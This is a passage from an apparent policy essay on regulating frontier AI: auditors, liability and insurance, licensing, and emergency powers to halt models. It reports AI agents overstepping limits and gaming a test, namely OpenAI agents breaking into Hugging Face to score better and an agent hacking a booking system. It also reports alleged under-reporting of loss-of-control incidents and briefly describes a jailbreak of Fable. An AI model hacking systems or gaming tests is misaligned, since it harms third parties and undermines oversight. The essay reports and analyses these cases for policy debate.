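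FINRA's record is mixed at best. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. A consulting firm found that FINRA never used its power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" in the first year. The firm thought at least 13 brokers deserved the label, but it advises lawyers who work on securities disputes, so it is not neutral. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a clear path from Hassabis's voluntary scheme to a mandatory one, with independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards.

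Lawsuits would do little to keep IVOs honest. The FRONTIER Act protects them from almost all claims over a catastrophe, except where a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection is reasonable, because few firms would take a job in which one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But it leaves the threat of losing their licence as the main pressure on IVOs to do the job well. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That would give IVOs a reason to be strict, but also to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which could make the most important warning easy to miss.

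### Enough qualified people, and access to secrets

SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Unlike accountants, AI auditors mostly lack such standards. Illinois will make the audits compulsory in 2028, whether or not the profession has developed them by then.

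The FRONTIER Act instead deals with the shortage by delaying the duty to hire an IVO until at least a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client. Companies wouldn't have to hire an auditor before one was available, but an administration that disliked the law could postpone the duty indefinitely by licensing nobody. Congress would at least learn of this from the Government Accountability Office, which would have to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

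Requiring auditors to be independent can also make it harder to find ones with enough expertise. Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so excluding them all would leave few candidates. Barring people only from assessing a recent employer would be less restrictive and might work nearly as well.

Cost is less of an obstacle for the companies that would need an IVO. At $1 million a person, a team of 20 would cost $20 million a year. A developer that only just counts as very large would spend about 0.6% of its average yearly AI spending on such a team, but one that only just counts as large would spend 6%, so the bill is right to exempt the smaller companies from this second check.

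Developers also worry about their secrets, with some justification, since thieves could target any outsider who handles model weights or descriptions of safeguards. The FRONTIER Act lets a company require compliance auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents. An IVO gets somewhat freer access, because any restrictions on it must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If a restriction materially limits the assessment, the IVO must describe the restriction in the report, so that officials can tell whether the IVO found no problem or was unable to look for one.

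## Could liability take the place of advance rules?

The light-touch case for liability is that a developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, even if no regulator has told it how. The developer doesn't need permission to release a model, and it chooses its own precautions. Because it knows its models better than a legislature does, it may find cheaper ways to make them safe than a statute would prescribe.

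The strength of the incentive depends partly on the type of liability:

- Negligence: a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused harm.
- Strict liability: a company pays for harm it causes, however careful it was.
- Vicarious liability: an employer pays for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful.

According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only negligence clearly applies to American AI developers now. Some states may decide that AI models are products, which would bring in stricter rules. Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts that see AI as socially useful will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). But he thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing,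 much as it has in computer security.

Liability already puts some pressure on developers over harm to individuals. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits over harm to teenagers who used chatbots. Such cases have an identifiable victim, a record of the conversations and a loss the company can afford, all of which may be missing in a catastrophe.

### A company cannot pay more than it owns

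Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 2% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a safeguard would cut the chance to 1%. The safeguard would prevent an average of $1 billion a year in damage. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so under strict liability the safeguard would save the developer an average of only $200 million a year. If the safeguard costs $500 million a year, the developer is better off financially without it.

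Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". The economist Steven Shavell showed that a judgment-proof party will disregard any liability above its assets, as *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains.

Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives a better incentive here, because a careful company may avoid liability altogether. The table assumes that a court would find the developer negligent without the safeguard and careful with it.

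| | Expected yearly loss without the safeguard | Expected yearly loss with it | Most the safeguard is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer under strict liability | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Developer under negligence | $400 million | $0 | $400 million |

Even under a negligence rule, the developer would refuse the $500 million safeguard. Its incentive to adopt the safeguard would be weaker still if it expected a jury to misjudge its precautions.

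The largest developers are worth far more than $20 billion, but Ramakrishnan points out that the worst disasters would bankrupt even them. Much of their value rests on expected future profits, which could disappear before victims collected damages. He adds that a company facing a ruinous judgment might take further risks to earn enough to survive, since it would have little left to lose.

### Harms that no lawsuit reaches

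A victim also has to show who caused the harm. In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. That person might blame the user, the company that supplied the agent, the developer of the underlying model or the cloud provider. If the model was open, its developer may never have known that the agent existed.

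Courts can often manage these problems. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court can infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light without examining its software. Ramakrishnan would similarly let a jury infer negligence when a model has clearly malfunctioned. But if a biological attack killed thousands of people, investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used, or whether it had made any difference.

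Some victims have no claim even when the cause is obvious. American negligence law mostly protects people against physical injury and property damage, and developers generally have no duty to avoid causing strangers purely financial loss. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may get nothing from the developer. Other victims have a claim but don't sue. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources to sue OpenAI and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*.

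The prospect of lawsuits also discourages companies from investigating and recording dangers. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for frontier AI, because society relies on developers to discover the risks.

### Can insurance and new duties repair it?

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as a level of damages that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of. In the example above, a policy of that size on top of the developer's own assets would raise the total available to $40 billion. Under strict liability, the safeguard would then be worth up to $400 million to the developer, provided the insurer lowered the premium to match the reduced risk. An insurer would find that reduction hard to calculate without past AI catastrophes to learn from.

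Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a scheme based on nuclear power. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for harm from events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would be capped, they would have to carry insurance, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation. Nuclear plants also need licences and undergo constant inspection, so the precedent does not show that liability works by itself. A cap also leaves others to bear any losses above it.

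The government could cover losses too large for private insurers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) discusses a state scheme that would do this and charge developers according to their risk. The paper concedes that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes instead to collect some of the money before the disaster. When a developer causes a smaller harm that points to an uninsurable risk, a court would add punitive damages, beyond what the victim lost. Suppose 50 such incidents happen for every $100 billion disaster, and the developer could pay only $20 billion of that loss. Spreading the missing $80 billion over the incidents would add $1.6 billion to the damages for each one. If 500 incidents happened for every disaster, the right amount to add would be $160 million, and no court could tell which ratio was correct.

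*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that such damages would be unprecedented, might violate the constitutional right to due process, and would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix. They would also give companies a strong reason to hide small incidents. Nobody could sue over an incident that harmed no one, however alarming it was.

A statutory duty of care would require developers to take reasonable care to protect specified people from specified harms. Since negligence law already covers injuries and property damage, a statute would add most by covering financial loss, or by letting officials enforce the duty before anyone is harmed. The duty has to be fairly narrow. Ramakrishnan warns that a general duty to avoid emotional distress could make a company liable for retiring a chatbot that its users had grown attached to. He wants courts to recognise a duty to guard against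 releasing agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. A legislature could write the same duty into law.

Congress disagrees about duties of care even for more familiar products. A Senate bill would require online platforms to use reasonable care in designing features that make minors use them more, but the House-passed KIDS Act left that requirement out. For frontier models, SB 1047 included a duty of reasonable care that critics called too vague. Even a well-drafted duty of care would not enable a company to pay damages that exceed what it has.

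### Who answers for an AI agent inside a company?

If an employee hacks a competitor to help the employer, the employer may have to pay damages even if it supervised the employee well. In his November 2026 article for the Cato Institute, Juan Londoño says the same rule does not apply when an AI agent does the same thing. He wants companies to bear the cost of their agents' misbehaviour so that they have a reason to contain the agents.

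Some lawyers see less of a gap. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* treats agents as tools whose actions the law attributes to their owners. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), the law rejects the idea that an AI's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability.

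Both views are partly right. A company can't blame its AI agent, but under negligence law the victim still has to prove that the company was careless, whereas the victim of a human employee only has to prove that the employee did wrong. Product liability wouldn't help much with the agents that worry Londoño, because it generally applies to products a company has sold or distributed. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would let people sue AI developers on product-liability principles, could therefore miss agents that a developer uses only internally.

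Extending vicarious liability to AI agents raises its own problems. Employers usually aren't liable for what an employee does after abandoning the job to pursue something unrelated, which lawyers call a "frolic". *Acting with AI* (2026) compares an agent's autonomous drift to a frolic. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on a test OpenAI had set, so they were arguably closer to overzealous employees.

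Ramakrishnan objects that courts would have to decide whether an AI had been "negligent", often with no comparable human to measure it against. Courts might also overlook the developer's own conduct. If a user tricks a model with a convincing story, the model may have responded reasonably even though the developer should have been monitoring for such tricks. He thinks courts would have little difficulty identifying acts that would be intentional wrongs if a human committed them, such as hiring a hitman.

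Congress could fill most of Londoño's gap by making a company that runs an agent internally liable for hacking, theft or fraud by the agent, even if the company had not been careless. This rule would be easier to justify than strict liability for everything a released model does, because the company controls the agent and can switch it off.

### The lawsuits over the 2026 break-ins

In late September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws, and LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission. LASST was not a victim of the attack, but it claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group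 over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has yet tested these claims. The state is seeking an injunction and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Each would pay $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as separate violations, or about $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed.

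Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports. Such an order would be an advance rule, and close to a licence, but a judge would impose it on one company rather than a legislature on all of them. People who prefer lawsuits to regulation because they want to avoid permission requirements may therefore face them anyway.

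These suits try to change OpenAI's conduct through existing law. As reported, none seeks compensation for Hugging Face, and none yet shows that the company that causes the harm ends up paying for it.

### Why some light-touch advocates resist liability

Adam Thierer recommends existing common-law remedies in place of new rules, but other opponents of regulation distrust those remedies. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, supported a federal moratorium partly to stop states from adopting conflicting liability rules that would hurt small developers. According to Weil's reply to him, *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Frazier also thought it premature to rely on tort law while norms for AI were still forming.

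Uncertainty is a real drawback of liability. A company can budget for a disclosure duty, but it may not learn what "reasonable care" required until years after it released a model. For small companies, legal fees are a bigger worry than enormous verdicts. A start-up worth $50 million can lose only $50 million, however large the judgment, but it has to pay its lawyers even when it wins.

Strict liability can also discourage useful releases. Suppose a model would bring society $1 billion in benefits and cause $100 million in damage through misuse, while its developer would earn only $50 million from it. Society gains from the release, but a developer liable for all the damage would withhold the model. Under negligence, a court can consider the benefits when it decides whether releasing the model was reasonable.

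Liability threatens open developers most, since they often earn little from a model and cannot control what people do with it later. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that publishes a model without any safeguards should be open to liability claims. He is much less sure about allowing claims against a developer whose safeguards someone else removed, because they might make open development prohibitively expensive.

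### Liability alongside disclosure

Liability works best as a complement to disclosure. A court can compare a company's conduct with its published safety framework, and victims can learn from an incident report who harmed them. A duty to investigate and report also counteracts the temptation to avoid looking for dangers. Trout writes that liability and insurance are "not a substitute for regulation", and a Lawfare article predicts that tort law will fill the gap until meaningful regulation arrives and then play a supporting role.

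Ramakrishnan used to be closer to the light-touch position. In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that such capabilities are emerging, and that independent parties need legal power to check developers' precautions before harm occurs. Weil still has more confidence in liability than Ramakrishnan does.

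Ramakrishnan also suggests ways to make lawsuits reinforce disclosure and audits. A developer that lost a case would pay extra damages if it had failed to disclose the incident or to hire independent investigators. Extra damages have no effect once compensating victims has used up everything a company owns, so after a catastrophe he would consider making its officers and directors personally liable if they had gone without outside checks. Their own wealth would cover very little of a $100 billion loss, but they would risk more than their jobs and shares when deciding whether to pay for a safeguard.

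## Should a government be able to block a model?

A government can require a licence before anyone trains or releases a model, or it can let developers proceed without one and keep an emergency power to halt a model that turns out to be dangerous. If an agency fails to act because it is short of staff or can't reach a decision, the model stays off the market under licensing but remains in use under an emergency power. Licensing also makes the developer prove that its model is safe enough, whereas an emergency power usually requires the government to prove that the model is dangerous. The European Commission can already restrict a model's availability in serious cases. Congress has not created such a power for AI, but in June 2026 an order from the Trump administration led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

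### The case for and against licensing

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. In May, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate a licensing agency that could also revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a more detailed case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and that capabilities spread quickly when others copy or steal a model. A regulator that acts only after something goes wrong may therefore be too late. They suggested licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, but acknowledged that the industry might capture its regulator.

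In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, turned the idea into a model bill. According to *RTFB*, in the newsletter thezvi, the bill combined permits with a new federal agency, monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers.

Delay is a drawback of licensing. Developers replace their best models every few months, so a six-month review could use up much of a model's commercial life. The public loses too if the model would have helped doctors or repaired faulty software. Officials also have an incentive to be slow, because people will blame them for approving a model that causes a disaster but will rarely notice the benefits of one they held up.

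Established companies can bear the delay of a review more easily than start-ups can. A start-up with costs of $10 million a month would spend $60 million during a six-month review before it earned anything from the model. An agency that relies on the largest developers for technical knowledge, and perhaps for future recruits, may also write standards that suit them.

Even a fast and independent agency would have to decide what counts as safe. A Semafor columnist writes in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that few expect anyone can truly certify an AI model as safe, because people use AI in every industry and evaluators learn from past mistakes. An agency without a reliable test could refuse nearly every model, or approve models on weak evidence and give the public false confidence.

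By 2025, Altman had turned against requiring approval before release, but licensing still has defenders, including Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who supports it for the final stage of his plan. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

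An emergency power to halt models burdens developers much less than licensing, since it affects only the models that officials halt. If it would work as well as licensing, then licensing fails the necessity step of the EU proportionality test. But it works as well only if officials learn of the danger in time and can act quickly, and if somebody can still switch the model off.

### What happened in 2026 without a statute

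The Trump administration began with a voluntary programme. In May 2026 President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Accounts differ on how much the order changed. Lawyers interviewed for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) said the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, points out that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

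Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
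3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose partners for early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The order provides that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was useful only for making a pathogen.

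Ten days later, on 12 June, the government moved from requests to an order. It sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

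The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

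If that description is accurate, the suspension was disproportionate. An attacker could have used another model, so withdrawing Fable did little to reduce the risk. Officials could also have asked Anthropic to block the technique, which would have been far less disruptive than cutting off hundreds of millions of people. But the description comes from Anthropic, and the government may have known more than it disclosed.

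On 26 June the government let more than 100 approved US organisations and agencies use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. However, Slaughter and May's interviewees said that restrictions on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both companies got the restrictions lifted within weeks through informal negotiation.

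The administration finished its voluntary framework for evaluating models in early August and invited companies to a meeting about it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy, and Semafor's columnist points out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. He still partly defends it, because he thinks the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, some of which it would want to keep private. That is a fair reason to hide test questions, but a weaker one for hiding what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

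### Why informal power worries light-touch advocates

Although the administration had rejected licensing on paper, the light-touch advocate Dean Ball saw the events of June as a licensing regime with unknown requirements, and Adam Thierer, another light-touch advocate, complained about the same process. A developer that wants to avoid another suspension has good reason to volunteer for tests, accept advice on whom to serve, and keep its objections private. Each concession may be reasonable, but none gives the company a decision it can appeal.

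In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how this kind of control grows. Officials tell developers they would like a role in decisions about security, though no law entitles them to one. The developers agree, partly because they fear what the government would do if they refused and partly because their own models alarm them. Officials then ask whether someone might find a jailbreak or steal a model, and developers can answer only that it is unlikely. That answer may never satisfy an intelligence official, so the requests continue. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and expects governments to take more control. He wants to divide that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies.

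The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call such interventions "presidential regulation". According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the two scholars consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an agency's ordinary work. Slaughter and May's interviewees gave Amazon as an example. When it raised concerns about Mythos, its point of contact was reportedly Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. A rival company or an investor could not know whom else to contact or what evidence would count.

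Ramzanali and Lenhart object to informal power, but they also want Congress to create a new expert agency with wide responsibilities for technology. The June suspension gave light-touch advocates their own reason to want a statute. The free-market American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the suspension as an example of the uncertainty that developers and governments face without a clear legal framework. Juan Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, wants Congress to look beyond regulating the industry and curb executive power. He sees a law on blocking models as useful largely because it would limit when the government may block one.

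The president has little reason to sign such a law. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that existing authorities were already adequate. An administration that can get a model withdrawn by sending a letter would lose power if it had to persuade a judge first. Londoño expects the threat of a veto to defeat heavy-handed bills, but the president could also veto Londoño's own proposal.

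### Comparing the proposals

Several proposals would give officials an explicit power to block a model. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Trahan's office, describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which is the version discussed below. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* outlines Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October. Crowell & Moring describe the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill, known mainly from what a Senate aide and lobbyists told Reuters.

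| Proposal | Trigger | Who orders the halt | Duration | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | After the order |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | Not reported | Before the halt |
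| Cato's conditions | A clear and largely objective threshold for catastrophic risk | A judge, at the request of one named agency | Not specified | Before the halt, faster in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain catastrophic incidents that an AI system has caused | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not reported | Not reported |
| Senate talks | Models the government considers unsafe; details unsettled | Unsettled, possibly with a role for courts | Not reported | Companies could challenge a decision |

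The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend development and internal use as well as release. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. A final order requires a written finding. Every order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed.

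A developer could ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

The bill would also make this process the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which answers part of the complaint about informal power. But the June directive relied on export controls and national security, and a future administration could cite those grounds instead to avoid the bill's limits. Anthropic's draft reportedly goes further by barring every federal body except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and by requiring Commerce to go to court.

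The AI Kill Switch Act's trigger is the easiest to prove, because officials would act after a catastrophe instead of predicting one. The Act would therefore do nothing to prevent the first disaster, though it could stop the same system from causing a second. It would also require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, without which a shutdown order from any official or judge might achieve little.

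### Can the threshold be clear-cut?

Londoño praises the figures in Anthropic's draft, 50 deaths and $1 billion, for being clear-cut. Investigators can count the dead after an event, but a government deciding beforehand whether to block a model has only a forecast, and the figures don't specify how likely the harm has to be.

Suppose one model has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people next month and another has a 90% chance of killing 40. The first would cause 100 deaths on average, but a judge could reasonably doubt whether a 1% chance is an "imminent risk". The second would cause 36 deaths on average, and it falls below the threshold even though the deaths are very likely. The FRONTIER Act has the same difficulty because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending" and gives no minimum probability or time limit.

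Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that enabled large-scale fraud. A high threshold is easier to defend when the power is to withdraw a general-purpose model from all its users. Police can pursue fraudsters, and a court can order a company to fix a particular product, without taking the model away from everyone else. But that defence fails if the bill also weakens those remedies.

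The threshold is high compared with recent events. None of the incidents that leading developers have disclosed had caused mass deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The harm done in the Hugging Face break-in would not have met the threshold. Officials could have argued that agents capable of that attack posed an imminent risk of a much larger one, but they would have needed evidence about what the agents were likely to do next.

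### Speed or protection from abuse?

Londoño acknowledges that strict safeguards for speech would slow the government's response to an incident. A government with wide discretion could stop an incident quickly, but it could also silence a company whose models produce content it dislikes. He would accept the delay, because the law usually requires a judge's approval before the government restrains speech or searches property, even when national security is at stake.

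How much the delay matters depends on the danger and on how often officials are wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspect model has a 0.1% chance each day of causing a $100 billion disaster, that a judge takes two days to decide, and that the model is worth $50 million a day to its users and developer. Suppose also that a wrongful order lasts the full 45 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for a provisional order. The table gives the average loss from each design, assuming that the judge always decides correctly.

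| Design | If the model really is dangerous | If the order is unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Official orders a 45-day halt | $0 | $2.25 billion |
| Judge decides first | $200 million | $0 |
| Official orders a two-day halt while a judge decides | $0 | $100 million |

With these numbers, requiring a judge first is better than the 45-day order if more than about 8% of orders would be unjustified. If the daily chance of disaster were 1%, that threshold would rise to about 47%, because two days of waiting would cost $2 billion. The short halt is better than the 45-day order however many orders are unjustified. At the lower daily risk, it is also better than waiting for a judge unless more than two-thirds of orders are unjustified.

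The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FRONTIER Act, since a developer could win its hearing before the 45 days ran out. It also leaves out the damage to free speech and the possibility that companies would obey improper requests to avoid an order. Still, 45 days is a long time for an order to stand without a judge's review. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have kept Fable off the market for more than twice as long.

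A short halt could follow the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the attorney general authorise surveillance immediately in an emergency but requires an application to a special court within seven days. Congress could let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for a few days, with the suspension ending automatically unless a judge extended it. This wouldn't satisfy Londoño, who wants a judge's approval first, but it would keep most of the protection he wants. It would also remove the strongest argument against requiring prior approval, which is that a catastrophe may happen while the government is still preparing its application.

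A judge has to understand the evidence, but few judges can assess whether a jailbreak gives an attacker anything new, and a cautious one might approve every request that mentions mass deaths. An independent evaluator could give the court an assessment that comes from neither the government nor the developer, though the developer may be paying for it.

### Would Anthropic's draft make a dangerous model harder to stop?

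Anthropic had long said that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company called for this power in a policy framework in June. Anthropic repeated the request in its statement on the suspension of Fable. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When Politico published the company's draft bill in October, many AI safety advocates thought the process in it was too hard to use.

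In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft may make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a court, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, the model's users and the public.

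Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, adds that the agency would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. He also complains that the draft would have the court consider the harms of blocking a model but not the harms of leaving it available. His comments appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Calvin's objection to asking whether a less restrictive measure would work is the weaker of the two complaints. That question is the ordinary necessity test, and a government that wants to shut down a product with millions of users should be able to answer it. The one-sided list of harms is harder to defend. A judge who had already found an imminent risk of mass deaths would presumably take those deaths into account, but a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had deliberately left them off the list. Refusing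 all deference also departs from the practice of EU courts, which give some deference to a regulator's technical judgments.

The comparison with existing law also depends on another provision, which according to Hashim and Calvin would stop states and their courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. At present a state attorney general can ask a state court for an order against a developer, as California and Florida have done with OpenAI. Those powers were not designed for frontier models and may prove weak. But if the draft barred these state suspensions and made federal ones very hard to obtain, some dangerous models that a court could stop today might stay on the market. Hashim's claim is therefore plausible, though he is right to say "arguably", since no court has settled how far the existing powers reach.

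Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, chiefly in the emergency power and the government's authority to write detailed rules. He could see a reason to limit both powers, since they are the ones a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse. Still, he thought new bills should be stronger than the FRONTIER Act because political support for AI safety had grown since July.

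Anthropic has more reason than most companies to fear that kind of abuse. The Pentagon banned it in February, and the June directive forced it to withdraw its best models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, concludes that the company worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. The company's experience makes its proposal look self-interested, but it is also good evidence that the danger of abuse is real.

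Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned the company's June framework into legislative language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that Commerce should be able to ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, "backed by an independent evaluator’s assessment". He promised to revise the provisions on state law and clarify that states could regulate a developer's capacity to shut a model down.

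The threshold Cimino describes is much lower than the one in the draft. A government can show that a model has dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards by testing it, but to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths, it must predict who will misuse the model and when. Anthropic could bring the bill closer to its stated aim by letting a court act on the test results, at least briefly while the developer fixes the safeguards.

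### When a halt comes too late

Every emergency power depends on someone telling the government about the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could learn of it from incident reports or from an auditor who refers an imminent risk. If reporting duties are as narrow as California's, the Secretary may have the legal power to stop an experiment but not know that it is happening. Better reporting would make an emergency power more effective and so weaken the case for licensing.

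Even a well-informed official can't stop people from using a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers, although an order could stop the developer from distributing more copies. Leicht notes that the safeguards that eventually satisfied the administration about Fable would never work for open models, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards through further training.

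The best remaining case for approval in advance is narrow. A legislature could let companies offer models through their own servers without permission, and require a review only before they publish the weights of a model that tests show can help with mass-casualty attacks. The review would still suffer from weak tests and slow officials, and it would achieve little if a foreign developer published an equally capable model the next month. But an emergency order would not work as well for published weights, so critics of the review would have to argue that it wouldn't reduce the risk or that its burdens outweigh its benefits.

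## Would a pause or limits on development be proportionate?

A pause or limit on development applies to every frontier developer, including careful ones, and can stop work on models that nobody has built yet, whereas an emergency order halts one model that officials think is dangerous. A pause or limit therefore needs more justification than a disclosure duty or an audit, but it isn't disproportionate by definition.

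### What people are proposing

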